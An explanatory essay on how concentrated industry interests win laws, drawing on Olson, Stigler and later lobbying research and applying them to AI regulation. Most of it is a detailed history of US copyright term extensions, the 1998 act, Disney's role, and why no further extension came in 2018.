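# Industry lobbying and how long AI laws last: lessons from copyright term extension

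## How can a few firms obtain a law that costs everyone else?

Industry lobbying is the effort of firms, trade associations and professional bodies to influence the laws and regulations that affect them. Economists and political scientists have studied it largely to explain why legislators who answer to voters regularly pass laws that enrich a small industry and leave most voters slightly worse off. The standard American example is the 1998 act of Congress that added twenty years to copyright terms, for existing works as well as new ones. The same question now arises over artificial intelligence, as legislatures write their first AI laws and companies that stand to gain or lose a great deal lobby over what goes into them. Safety advocates, who want such laws in order to prevent catastrophic harm, must decide whether to work with those companies or against them, and the choice may matter for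 decades if the laws last. Most of the relevant theory dates from the 1960s and 1970s.

### Small groups and large ones

Before the American economist Mancur Olson published *The Logic of Collective Action* in 1965, social scientists often assumed that people with a common interest would act to further it. In *collective action*, a dictionary entry summarising the book, Olson (2008) gives the example of farmers who would all gain from a tariff on imported crops. Each farmer gets the higher price whether or not he pays dues to the organisation that lobbies for the tariff, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether it passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps his money, which economists call free riding, and if all the farmers do so, nobody lobbies for the tariff they all want.

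Free riding gets worse as the group grows. In a group of ten identical members, each receives a tenth of any benefit one of them wins for the group, which may be enough to make acting alone worthwhile. Ten firms can also bargain with one another, because each will notice if another stops contributing. In a group of a million, each member receives a millionth, and nobody notices who has dropped out. Large groups sometimes organise, but Olson argued that they need what he called selective incentives, meaning rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual contributes. Trade unions have made membership a condition of employment. Associations of doctors and lawyers offer referrals, insurance and professional publications. Consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed have nothing comparable, and Olson observed that most consumers in every major country belong to no organisation that works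 mainly for them.

Suppose a bill would give ten firms $10 million each and cost 300 million people 50 cents each through slightly higher prices. The firms would gain $100 million and the public would lose $150 million, leaving the country $50 million poorer. Suppose also that a $1 million lobbying campaign would raise the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. That increase is worth $2 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for the entire campaign even if the other nine gave nothing. A citizen who could lower the bill's chances by 20 points alone would gain only ten cents, which is worth less than the time it takes to read one article about the bill. If an organiser could collect ten cents from everybody, opponents would have $30 million to spend, and each would still come out 40 cents ahead if the bill failed, but no organiser can do this without the power to tax.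 The firms are a concentrated interest, a small group in which each member has a lot at stake, and the public is a diffuse interest, a large group in which each member has very little at stake.

### What industries want from the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, applied this reasoning to regulation in 1971. In *The theory of economic regulation*, he proposed that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its benefit. Many economists then thought of regulation as a public service that sometimes went wrong. An industry can get cash, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products, and fixed prices from the state. Industries usually prefer something other than cash. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. He estimated that a payment of $2.5 billion would have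 pleased the industry as much, but refiners preferred the quota because they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new firm that entered the business. Economists use the word rent for income that a firm receives because a law shields it from competition.

Stigler thought that voters would reject the oil quota if they knew what it cost and could vote on it directly. Instead, they elect representatives who decide hundreds of matters at once. A representative who refuses favours to ten industries gives each of them a reason to finance an opponent. The voters who bear the costs do not unite to defend the representative, because hardly anyone chooses a candidate based on oil quotas, farm subsidies and surplus navy shipyards, even taken together.

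Stigler's most detailed evidence concerned trucks, a new technology that was taking freight from the railways by the early 1930s. Every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the train. Across the states, he found tighter weight limits where rail hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks. These two factors and the quality of the roads accounted for roughly half the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

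The pattern fits Stigler's theory but doesn't prove it. Carrigan and Coglianese's handbook chapter on his article, *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, relays the alternative explanation that thinly populated states have long rail hauls, and heavy trucks on their empty roads also endanger fewer people. The chapter adds that events soon counted against the strong version of Stigler's claim. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines, trucking, telecommunications and natural gas, and the environmental and consumer movements won extensive new rules that industry had opposed.

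Stigler's article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although it does not use the phrase. People often apply the term to any rule that suits an industry. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss define it more narrowly. In their definition, which The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes, regulation must be repeatedly turned away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Moss and Carpenter also report that newer empirical work shows capture is a matter of degree.

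Sam Peltzman, who turned Stigler's theory into a formal model, relaxed it in a similar way. His regulators seek the mix of benefits that wins them the most support from consumers and firms combined. That mix can both protect the public and favour large companies. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of his examples. American drug law requires proof that a new drug is safe and effective, which big established firms can afford far more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make banks safer, but its compliance costs drove out many small banks.

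### Laws that the theory seems to forbid

Concentrated interests do not always beat diffuse ones. Clean-air laws passed even though their gains are diffuse and their costs are concentrated. The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012) describes how the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who pays and who gains. The ten-firm bill, with its concentrated gains and diffuse costs, belongs to what he called clientelist politics. Where both gains and costs are concentrated, organised groups fight each other, and where both are diffuse, majorities decide. Wilson called the politics of clean-air laws entrepreneurial, since somebody has to organise on behalf of beneficiaries who will not organise themselves. A safety rule for AI developers, the companies that train AI models, mostly belongs in this category too, because a few firms pay and everyone is a little safer.

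Firms can sometimes obtain such a law when another group supports it on moral grounds. The economist Bruce Yandle began reviewing proposed regulations in Washington in 1976 and expected companies to welcome his efforts against expensive rules, but some feared he would succeed. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained why, using the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, supported them because the laws shut down their legal competition for a day. Politicians could satisfy both groups and defend the laws with the Baptists' arguments.

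A law's moral and commercial supporters need not meet, like each other or want the same thing from it. Yandle later went further, concluding that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, according to the Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers & Baptists*. In his 1983 essay, he drew on individual episodes and did not count the rules that passed with only moral or only commercial support, so the idea explains particular cases better than it predicts new ones.

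Mixed coalitions of this kind are common, but they do not always win. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes two. American telephone companies wanted Congress to abolish a 3 percent excise tax on phone service. They paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer groups and organisations of Mexican-Americans, who had some of the highest long-distance bills, to give it what one member called "a human face". The campaign failed. In the other case, drug companies and AIDS activists, usually opponents, jointly asked for more federal money to buy drugs for patients without adequate insurance. The companies contributed $5,000 each and the activist groups $500 each, and the coalition got the funding.

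### How much does money buy?

Those two cases come from the most systematic study of American lobbying. Most earlier research had started from well-known disputes, but Baumgartner and his four co-authors wanted a fair sample of what lobbyists work on. They drew organisations at random from federal disclosure reports, giving busier ones a greater chance of selection, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue he or she had worked on most recently. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each of the resulting 98 issues for about four years.

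Policy did not change on most issues. It was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years and on 58 after four. Between opposing sides on the same issue, the side with more of a given resource, such as lobbying spending or campaign contributions, won between 45 and 56 percent of the time, which is close to chance.

The ten-firm example assumed that nobody organises against the bill, but in this sample somebody usually did, so the result is weaker evidence against Olson and Stigler than it looks. When rich interests lobbied, other rich interests tended to lobby against them. Wealthy and poor groups also worked for the same outcome, so individual wealth could not track success closely. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance of resources. In seven of them the richer side was defending existing policy, and it succeeded in six. In the other twelve the richer side wanted change and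 got it in five, which is roughly the rate of change in the whole sample. The numbers are small, but they suggest that money is better at blocking a law than at obtaining one. The team's statistical model also suggests this, though less strongly. Moving a side from relatively poor to relatively rich raised a defender's estimated chance of preserving existing policy for two years from 76 to 94 percent, and a challenger's chance of changing it from 17 to 32 percent. Both effects weakened over four years. The position of the president's administration had a larger effect than either. When it pushed for change, a defender's two-year chance fell from 88 to 29 percent.

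The researchers warn against concluding that money is unimportant. Existing policy is the product of earlier lobbying, so an industry that won its law twenty years ago appears in the data as easily defending the status quo. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reports the political scientist Martin Gilens's finding that the positions of a small top tier of interest groups predict which policies the government adopts, even though total spending on the two sides tends to cancel out. The sample also probably undercounts minor regulatory matters handled entirely within agencies, where capture would be easiest to miss, because the specialists who work on them often do not register as lobbyists.

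### Quiet and noisy politics

An industry's influence also depends on how much attention voters pay. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied the rules on corporate takeovers in Europe and Japan, a subject very important to managers but of little interest to voters. He concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up". He defined salience as an issue's importance to the average voter compared with other issues, in a passage that Understanding Society's *Quiet politics* (2011) quotes. When salience is low, politicians defer to experts, many of whom work for the industry. Once voters start paying attention, politicians have a reason to look elsewhere for guidance.

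In the ten-firm example, news coverage makes it easier for citizens to find out about the bill, and anger may make them care about it beyond their 50 cents. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021), which revisits the argument, treats media coverage as the main way in which groups with little money can win. It cites Swiss referendums on immigration and executive pay in which voters overruled a united business lobby. But Swiss business associations also defeated a proposed inheritance tax, in full public view, by persuading people that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. Attention weakens business on average but does not guarantee its defeat. The public also cannot follow everything, so a company that loses the main vote may still get its way in definitions and exemptions that the news does not cover.

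### Two kinds of incumbent in AI politics

An incumbent is an established firm or industry with a position to protect. AI politics has two kinds. The first is the threatened industry, an industry or profession whose income AI may reduce, such as publishing, music, film, law or medicine. It resembles the railways in the 1930s. The second is the AI developer, especially the few largest. These resemble Peltzman's big drug companies, because a costly rule hurts them but may hurt their smaller rivals more.

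Most academic writing on regulatory capture in AI is about capture by developers. *Regulating AI* (Callander 2025) argues that policymakers can learn what the right rules are only by letting the industry grow, but by then it may have the political power to block them. The first firms to succeed can also lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach and hold back later entrants. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) likewise expects the large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them. Callander and Dickinson disagree about whether an early statute would escape the industry's influence or give the industry something to capture. Dickinson would write few new statutes and rely mostly on the general law of contract, fraud and liability for harm. Callander wants legislatures to give a chosen agency authority over AI before the industry becomes too strong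 to regulate.

Neither argument covers threatened industries in much depth, although they are also concentrated interests and in some respects better placed. Callander lists four sources of a group's political power: the number of votes it can deliver, public sympathy, money, and where its voters live. Developers have the money, but doctors, teachers and local newspapers have members in nearly every district and probably more public sympathy.

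The aims of the two kinds often conflict. Publishers want developers to ask permission and pay for the text on which they train models, and developers want to train freely. Lawyers have reason to want legal advice restricted to licensed people, and companies selling AI systems that give such advice have reason to oppose them. Baumgartner's team found that in fights of this sort between concentrated interests, rich sides cancelled each other out. But some firms have interests on both sides. A film studio may object to AI training and also use AI to cut its own costs. A law that made every developer pay for training text would bring publishers income, and it could also shield the largest developers from smaller rivals unable to afford the fees.

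Safety advocates want to prevent a catastrophe, which is not the business of either kind of incumbent. A rule on payment for training text may do nothing toward that goal. A testing requirement that only the largest developers can afford might help, and those developers would earn rents from it for as long as it stayed in force.

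## How did copyright in the United States come to last so long?

Copyright is the exclusive right to copy, sell and adapt a creative work for a limited time. The usual justification is that writing a novel or making a film costs far more than copying one, so without protection copiers could push the price down before the author had earned back the cost. Congress first granted copyright nationwide in 1790, for a term of 14 years that an author still living at the end of it could renew for another 14. Congress has since passed four general extensions and several temporary ones, and a film released in 1940 can now stay in copyright until the end of 2035.

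### From 14 years to 75

The first extension owed a great deal to one author and his son-in-law. Noah Webster was nearly seventy and finishing two decades of work on *An American Dictionary of the English Language* when he visited England in 1825 and learned that British authors now had 28 years of protection, and longer if they outlived that term. *Commentary on the Copyright Act 1831* (Bracha, 2008) describes the campaign that followed. Webster asked Congress for a permanent right, and the head of the House Judiciary Committee replied that he would support a longer term but saw objections to a perpetual one. Little happened until 1829, when William Ellsworth, who had married Webster's eldest daughter, entered the House and joined the committee. Ellsworth sought both a private extension for Webster's older spelling book and a general bill. The committee had always refused requests from individual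 authors, and he wrote to Webster that there was "much more chance for your bill than your petition".

The 1831 act doubled the first term to 28 years, kept the 14-year renewal, and let an author's widow and children renew. It covered books already in copyright, including Webster's dictionary. Ellsworth's main public argument was that American authors deserved terms closer to those abroad. He collected the foreign terms by writing to European ministers, and several of the figures he gave the House were wrong. For example, he reported that copyright in Germany was perpetual, but no German state had such a law.

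In the early 1900s, authors asked for a longer term. Much of Europe belonged to the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty whose standard term became the author's life plus 50 years. Mark Twain told Congress in 1906 that this would satisfy any reasonable author, because it would provide for his daughters. "Let the grand-children take care of themselves," he added, in testimony that the law professor Peter Jaszi quotes in *What Didn't Happen*. Congress did not adopt the Berne term, but its 1909 act lengthened the renewal period to 28 years, for a maximum of 56, and again covered existing works.

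By 1962 Congress had begun to rewrite the whole copyright statute, and people following the work expected the new law to lengthen the term. Meanwhile, copyrights from 1906 were reaching the end of their 56 years, and a stopgap bill would extend them until the new statute was ready. The Justice Department objected that the public had an interest in seeing works pass early into the public domain, where anyone may use them without permission. Hale Boggs, the powerful House majority whip, took the unusual step of testifying before another member's committee to answer the objection. He said that the public gained nothing when a copyright expired, since a ticket to a Beethoven concert cost as much as a ticket to hear living composers. Congress passed the bill and then eight more like it, because the rewriting took 14 years.

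The 1976 act set the copyright term for new works at the author's life plus 50 years. Older works kept a fixed term, which the act lengthened by 19 years to 75. The act also abolished renewal for new works, and Jaszi considers this the most dramatic extension in American history. Under the old system, fewer than 15 percent of owners renewed, so most works entered the public domain after 28 years.

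| Act | Longest term for new works | Longest term for works already in copyright |
|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 28 years | (first national law) |
| 1831 | 42 years | 42 years |
| 1909 | 56 years | 56 years |
| 1976 | Author's life plus 50 years, or 75 years for works made for an employer | 75 years |
| 1998 | Author's life plus 70 years, or 95 years for works made for an employer | 95 years |

Copyright came to last so long in large part because the extensions covered existing works, which gave their owners a reason to seek the next one. Under the 1909 act, the copyright on a novel published in 1923 and renewed by its author would have ended in 1979. The 1976 act moved that date to the end of 1998, and the 1998 act moved it to the end of 2018. Each time the date came near, the owner stood to lose a known income within a few years and had a strong reason to ask for more time. If the 1976 act had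 covered only new works, everything published before 1942 would have been in the public domain by 1998. That includes the works of the 1920s and 1930s, whose copyrights were the most immediately at stake in the 1990s. Most of the people who campaigned for the 1998 act would then have had no copyrights close to expiring, and so little reason to campaign.

Extensions also prevented the rise of businesses that would have had a concentrated interest in opposing them. Publishers could sell cheap reprints of 1923 novels, and film-makers could adapt them without paying, only after the copyrights ended.

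Every longer term also became an argument for the next one. In 1962, the coming act was bound to treat future owners better than current ones, so, Jaszi writes, some relief for current owners was politically necessary. Longer terms in Europe likewise left American owners worse off than European ones. In 1995, Jaszi testified against adding another 20 years, calling the extension a down payment on "perpetual copyright on the installment plan". He was later happy that this prediction proved wrong.

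### What twenty more years are worth

An owner whose copyright is about to expire gains far more from an extension than an author who is just starting to write. The reason is that money in the distant future is worth little now. At 7 percent interest, a dollar invested today grows to $1.07 in a year and to about $224 in 80 years, so a dollar due in 80 years is worth less than half a cent today. The value today of $1 a year for *n* years is the sum of all those shrunken dollars:

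(1 − 1.07⁻ⁿ) ÷ 0.07

Suppose an author writes a book and lives for another 30 years. A term of life plus 50 years protects the book for 80 years, and $1 a year over that time is worth $14.22 under the formula. A term of life plus 70 years protects it for 100 years, which raises the value to $14.27. The 20 extra years add about 5 cents, or a third of one percent.

For the owner of an old song whose copyright expires tonight, the extra 20 years start tomorrow, and $1 a year for those 20 years is worth $10.59. That is 224 times as much as it is worth to the new author, because the payments arrive 80 years sooner. If each work earns $50,000 a year, the extension is worth about $530,000 to the owner of the old song and about $2,400 to the new author. That is enough for the owner of the old song to pay for a lobbyist, but too little to give the new author a reason to hire one.

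Seventeen economists made the case about new authors to the Supreme Court when Eric Eldred, who published out-of-copyright books online, challenged the 1998 act. Eldred lost. The economists included five Nobel laureates and ranged politically from Kenneth Arrow to Milton Friedman. *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Arrow and colleagues, 2002) used the 80-year example and the 7 percent rate, and reached the same third of a percent. In its appendix, the gain is 1.28 percent at a 5 percent interest rate and 0.04 percent at 10 percent. All these figures overstate the gain, because they assume that a book sells as well in its hundredth year as in its first.

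The economists did not calculate the $10.59, but they made the matching point about costs. A loss to consumers today is 224 times as large, in present value, as the same loss in 80 years, so nearly all the harm from the act came from extending copyright on existing works. Readers would pay monopoly prices for longer, and some would go without. Writers and film-makers who wanted to build on old material would have to find and pay its owners, who might be numerous or unaware that they owned anything. The public would get no extra works in return, because the works already existed. The economists called the extra income on them "simply a windfall". They also concluded that the hope of further extensions would do little to make authors write more, since a copyright that never ended would be worth only 0.12 percent more than one lasting 100 years.

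Liebowitz and Margolis (2005), in *Seventeen Famous Economists Weigh In on Copyright*, object to part of this. They argue that a small payment can have a large effect if many people are close to deciding to write. For example, a slightly higher fee might persuade a part-time composer to leave an office job. The important question is how many new works the money would prompt, which the economists had not measured. The objection is logically sound, but Liebowitz and Margolis offer no evidence that a third of a percent more pay would persuade that many writers, and they do not say that the act was efficient. They agree that extending old copyrights gives no incentive to create.

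They do argue that old works may need owners for other reasons, since an owner may be better than the public at large at preserving films and keeping books in print. The seventeen economists had already argued that few works are still worth such investment after 75 years, that a new translation gets its own copyright, and that trademark law protects a brand. The case for ownership is strongest for old films, which decay without constant care, and weakest for books, which other publishers can reprint.

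Congress had its own estimate of the windfall to copyright owners. In *Copyright Term Extension* (1998), Edward Rappaport, an economist at the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sampled the renewal records for works from 1922 to 1941 and checked how many were still on sale. About 12 percent of the renewed books were in print, 11 percent of the songs were on a current recording, and just under half of the films were available to broadcasters. Using typical royalties, he estimated that owners would collect an extra $53 million in 2002 and $317 million in 2017, in 1997 prices, though his summary rounds the second figure up to about $330 million. If the extra royalties rise steadily between the years he reports, they total about $2.8 billion over two decades, or $1.2 billion in 1998 money discounted at 7 percent.

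Rappaport expected that without the extension, competition would have cut prices by the same amount, so the owners' gain was the consumers' loss. This works out at roughly 18 cents per American in 2002 and a dollar in 2017. The true sum is probably higher, since he left out payments for adaptations, the value of photographs, and single-reel films such as *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey Mouse. His own discount rate was 4 percent, which gives future income more weight. At that rate, 20 extra years add about 3 percent to the value of a new work with 75 years of protection. The extra years are still worth 19 times as much to an owner whose copyright is about to expire as to the owner of a new work.

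Some members of Congress wanted to charge owners a fee for the extra years and use the money to support new art. Rappaport wrote his report partly to assess this idea. He concluded that a fee would not raise prices or make any work harder to obtain, because a work would enter the public domain if its owner refused to pay. All old works that no longer earned anything would have become free to use. The act that passed charged no fee and extended every copyright automatically.

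### How the 1998 act passed

European policy gave supporters of a longer American copyright term an argument. In 1993 the European Union directed its members to protect works for the author's life plus 70 years. Some members already had longer terms to make up for the world wars, and the directive made the rest match. European countries also applied the rule of the shorter term, under which a country protects a foreign work for no longer than the work's own country does. American works would therefore lose protection in Europe sooner than European ones. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1998), a supporter described the extension as good for the balance of trade.

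The trade argument had some merit. The seventeen economists accepted that the act would move money from European consumers to American copyright owners. But it would also move money from American consumers to the same owners, and only the money from Europeans could count as a national gain. The Congressional Research Service (1995) reported that opponents considered the trade argument baseless or unproven. Ellsworth had made much the same argument for a longer term in 1830.

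Songwriters and their families were the first in the United States to push for the longer copyright term. According to the legal scholar Zvi Rosen, in *The Steamboat Willie Smokescreen*, they worked through the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP), which collects royalties when businesses and broadcasters play music in public. Rappaport's data show what they had at stake. Songs from the 1930s and 1940s had lasted unusually well, and "Body and Soul" (1930) was on more than 250 albums. Writers or their heirs typically received half of a song's royalties, while studios usually kept all the income from films of that age.

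Congress held hearings in 1995. Quincy Jones, Bob Dylan, Don Henley and Stephen Sondheim testified or sent letters in favour of a longer term. Henley compared a song to a house that its builder can leave to his children, and they to theirs. Others said that people were living longer and having children later, so life plus 50 no longer covered an author's grandchildren. The government later told the Supreme Court that the Berne Convention had chosen its term in 1908 for the sake of children and grandchildren. Jaszi found nothing to support this in the records of the 1908 conference, and could trace the idea back only to a 1959 article by a French-language writer who cited no authority for it. The argument also did not apply to works made for an employer, which do not pass to an author's family but received the same 20-year extension.

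The most effective opposition came from restaurants, which had no stake in copyrights from the 1920s but wanted to play radio and television to their customers without paying for the music. An existing exemption covered small businesses with ordinary home equipment, and the National Restaurant Association and its allies in Congress insisted on a wider one in return for the extension. A Senate committee approved an extension bill in July 1996, but it did not become law. Elton Gallegly, a California Republican, introduced a new version in the House in February 1997, and Orrin Hatch, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced one in the Senate in March. Howard Coble, who chaired the House subcommittee on intellectual property, introduced a revised bill that October.

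The House passed Coble's bill by voice vote on 25 March 1998. According to Schrader (1998), in *Copyright Term Extension and Music Licensing*, the bill gave restaurants and shops a broader exemption, local arbitration of disputes over royalty rates, and an end to landlords' liability for music their tenants played. ASCAP and the restaurants then negotiated a compromise, which passed as the Fairness in Music Licensing Act, the second part of the same law. The supporter quoted in the Congressional Record called it "a bitter pill to swallow". Songwriters gave up some of the royalties restaurants owed them in exchange for 20 more years of royalties.

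Librarians and consumer organisations opposed the extension itself. The American Library Association asked its 54,000 individual members to telephone their representatives, and won an exemption that lets libraries copy a work during the last 20 years of its copyright if nobody is selling it at a reasonable price. Authors and their heirs also gained a new chance to take back rights they had sold, so that publishers would not keep all of the extra income. The groups that could organise each received something, but the length of the extension did not change. People who might have bought cheaper novels, or written plays based on them, got nothing comparable.

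On 7 October 1998 the Senate passed the final bill by unanimous consent, which means that no senator objected, and the House passed it by voice vote. Neither chamber took a recorded vote, so voters could not have found out how their own representatives had voted. President Clinton signed it on 27 October. The bill was named after Sonny Bono, a songwriter and congressman who had supported it and had died in a skiing accident in January. Culpepper's concept of quiet politics, in which business does best on issues that voters ignore, describes the episode well.

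### How much of it was Disney's doing?

The act is best known as the Mickey Mouse Protection Act. In the popular story, Disney was due to lose its copyright in *Steamboat Willie* at the end of 2003 and paid Congress to change the law. *The Mouse That Ate the Public Domain* (Sprigman 2002) opens with Disney's representatives coming to Washington for help. According to an article at ProMarket, Congress has for 40 years changed the law whenever Mickey's copyright was about to expire.

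Disney lobbied hard for longer copyright terms. The Los Angeles Times' *Disney Wins Big in Battle to Keep Company Icons* reports that more than a decade before 2003, the company's president, Frank Wells, asked his lawyers how to keep its characters out of the public domain and called this the most important issue the company faced. Disney's Washington lobbyist, Preston Padden, worked with Jack Valenti of the Motion Picture Association of America, who had known the key legislators for decades. In 1998, Padden arranged a meeting between Disney's chairman, Michael Eisner, and the Senate majority leader, Trent Lott. Lott then backed the extension bill.

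CBS News' *Copyright Extension Bill OK'd* (October 1998) has the best contemporary figures for campaign contributions. Disney's political action committee, the fund through which a company's employees give to candidates, had contributed to 10 of the 13 initial sponsors in the House and 8 of the 12 in the Senate. It gave $5,000 each to Coble and Howard Berman, a senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, and $6,000 to Hatch. Lott received $1,000 on 16 June, the day he signed on as a co-sponsor. Time Warner's fund gave $7,000 to Coble and $10,000 each to Hatch and Tom Daschle, the leader of the Senate Democrats.

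Nova Southeastern University's *The Shocking Truth Behind the Passage of the Sonny Bono Copyright Extension* argues that these sums are too small to have bought anything, since a majority leader who was for sale would surely cost more than $1,000. It also traced a claim that "the Disney Group" had spent millions on the act, and found that the total included every contribution from the film, television, radio and music industries to every member of Congress, for any purpose. The larger figures therefore don't show what Disney spent on the act. But the small size of the gifts is weaker evidence than it looks, because federal law limited a committee of this kind to $5,000 per candidate in each election. Eisner did get a hearing, and gifts of that size are more plausibly a way of getting one than of buying a vote.

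Rosen's case against the popular story depends more on who acted and when. Congress had lengthened copyright in 1831 and 1909, before Disney existed. Disney was not among the organisations pushing for a longer term before the 1976 act, although the Christian Science church was. Songwriters started the 1990s campaign. *Who Framed Mickey Mouse?* (Rosen, 2024) describes a broad coalition of composers, music publishers and other copyright industries, with Disney as one member. The film companies also put substantial effort into another 1998 bill, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which made it illegal to break the copy protection on DVDs.

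The Los Angeles Times article credits Disney with the victory but supports Rosen on the timing. Its sources said that Disney decided to seek a new law only in 1996, after the European directive had given it a respectable argument. By then the songwriters had been at work for three years and the hearings were over. The sources were insiders praising a colleague's lobbying, and lobbyists benefit from a reputation for winning. Rosen is also arguing a point, that anger at Disney distracts people from how little the large internet platforms pay musicians and other creators, but his chronology doesn't depend on it.

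Disney's influence was probably greatest in the Senate in the last few months. CBS News dates Eisner's conversation with Lott to June 1998, three months after the House had passed its bill, and Lott, as majority leader, had a large say in which bills reached the floor. Rosen accepts that the meetings "surely helped" but doubts that they decided the outcome. The restaurants still had to be satisfied, and Disney could not do that alone, because the royalties the restaurants wanted to stop paying belonged to songwriters and music publishers.

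## Why was copyright neither extended again nor cut back?

The 1998 act put off the next expiries until the end of 2018. Owners of works from 1923 then faced the same loss of income that had led earlier owners to lobby Congress. A 2013 Washington Post article, quoted by Rosen, called a new lobbying push "almost inevitable", but it never came. According to Jaszi, nobody introduced an extension bill in either chamber of the 2017–2018 Congress, and the Senate finished its last substantive business on 27 December 2018. Works from 1923 entered the public domain on 1 January 2019, and another year's works have followed each January. *Steamboat Willie* entered in 2024. Books, films and compositions from 1930 followed in January 2026, as Smithsonian magazine's *Happy Public Domain Day to All Who Celebrate* reports. They include "Body and Soul", one of the songs that had given songwriters a strong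 reason to seek extension in the 1990s.

Congress has also kept the 20 years that the 1998 act added to copyright terms. A film from 1931 will enter the public domain in January 2027. Without the act, it would have done so in January 2007.

Baumgartner's team found that Congress leaves most policies alone, but this poorly explains why Congress did not extend copyright again in 2018, because extensions had been routine. Congress had passed eleven between 1962 and 1998, counting the stopgap bills.

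### Why nobody asked for another extension

Jaszi thinks the internet changed people's idea of what the public domain was for, though he calls his essay speculation. Until the 1990s, both sides argued mainly about prices. In 1995 Bruce Lehman, who ran the Patent and Trademark Office, asked a Senate committee whether shoppers noticed any difference in price between Shakespeare and a book still in copyright. He also suggested that far more old films had disappeared because no one owned them than had been reissued as cheap videocassettes. Defenders of the public domain had no strong reply as long as the benefit at issue was slightly cheaper books.

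Web browsers, scanners and editing software then made old works useful to ordinary people. The Internet Archive, a free online library, opened its collections to public searching in 2001. People could find an old photograph or song, alter it and publish the result the same day, without visiting a library to copy it by hand. Jaszi argues that this made the public domain look like a stock of raw material, and that within two decades periodic extension went from uncontroversial to "politically toxic". He also gives some credit to Eldred's lawsuit, whose supporters took up the slogan "Free the Mouse". He considers the focus on Disney misleading as history but very effective for organising people.

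This explains why opponents were easier to find in 2018 than in 1998, but not who would have organised them. Someone who remixes old films has only a small stake in how long copyright lasts, and Olson's free-rider problem applies to remixers as much as to consumers. From 2005, people who held the new attitude also campaigned for relief for users of orphan works, whose owners nobody can identify or find, but Congress never passed it. A diffuse group that cannot get a law passed may still be able to block one.

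In January 2012, internet users and companies blocked two copyright bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. The bills would have let courts order search engines, payment companies and others to stop dealing with foreign websites accused of piracy, but would not have changed copyright terms. The film and music industries backed them, and PIPA had cleared its Senate committee unanimously. On 18 January, the English Wikipedia shut for a day, Reddit shut for 12 hours, and Google put a black bar over its logo and linked to a petition. Two days later, the leaders responsible for the bills in both chambers shelved them. The websites had overcome free riding by making protest almost effortless for users, and the technology companies had a strong reason to act because SOPA would have imposed duties on them.

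*In 2024 Mickey Mouse Will Finally Enter the Public Domain* credits this alliance of Google, Wikipedia editors and Reddit moderators with keeping another extension off the agenda. It overstates the contrast with 1998 by claiming that there was no organised opposition then. Librarians opposed that extension, but the newer opponents were much stronger. Dalton (2023), in *Mickey Mouse will soon belong to everyone*, notes that some of these newer opponents had money at stake. Google had its book-scanning project, and Amazon had a publishing arm that sold a great deal of fan fiction.

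Technology companies already had political influence in 1998. According to Rosen, they and the telephone companies refused to accept the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that year unless it limited their liability for what users posted. They got those limits, and President Clinton signed the act the day after he signed the term extension. The extension cost them almost nothing, so they didn't stop it. By 2018 they had more reason to object, and people in Washington had seen how many voters they could reach.

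The evidence that they deterred an extension is indirect, because nobody proposed one. A small episode in 2018 suggests that any proposal would have met quick resistance. A US government fact sheet on a trade deal with Mexico seemed to promise a copyright term of life plus 75 years. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright Confusion and the U.S.-Mexican Trade Deal* describes a "firestorm of controversy", after which officials rewrote the sheet to clarify that the general minimum was life plus 70.

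Rosen doubts that copyright owners much wanted another extension. He says they cared more by then about section 512, the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that protects platforms such as YouTube. A platform is not liable for infringing uploads if it doesn't know about them and removes them when the owner complains. If the uploader disputes the complaint, the platform must restore the material in under three weeks unless the owner sues in federal court. Owners say that new copies appear as fast as they can report old ones, and that small owners can't afford to sue. In 2020 the US Copyright Office concluded that the system had become "unbalanced" to owners' detriment. Senate hearings followed, and in 2022 two senators, one from each party, introduced a reform bill that owners welcomed.

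Rosen also points out that the Copyright Office received more than 92,000 comments when it studied section 512, while the major owners showed no interest in longer terms. The number is weak evidence of owners' priorities, because the campaign group Fight for the Future collected tens of thousands of those comments from people who thought owners were abusing the complaint system. The hearings and the bill are better evidence, and Disney's situation also supports Rosen. The company had shown *Steamboat Willie* free on YouTube since 2009. It kept its copyright in later versions of Mickey Mouse and its trademark in the character, so it lost little when the film's copyright expired.

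Rosen's explanation fits songwriters' families less well. A song that still sold in 2018 was worth as much to its owner as a comparable song had been in 1998, and 20 more years of copyright would have been worth more than ten times its annual royalties. But songwriters could no longer make their best argument, that copyright lasted longer in Europe. After 1998 the European and American terms were close, as Dalton notes, and Europe had not lengthened its terms since.

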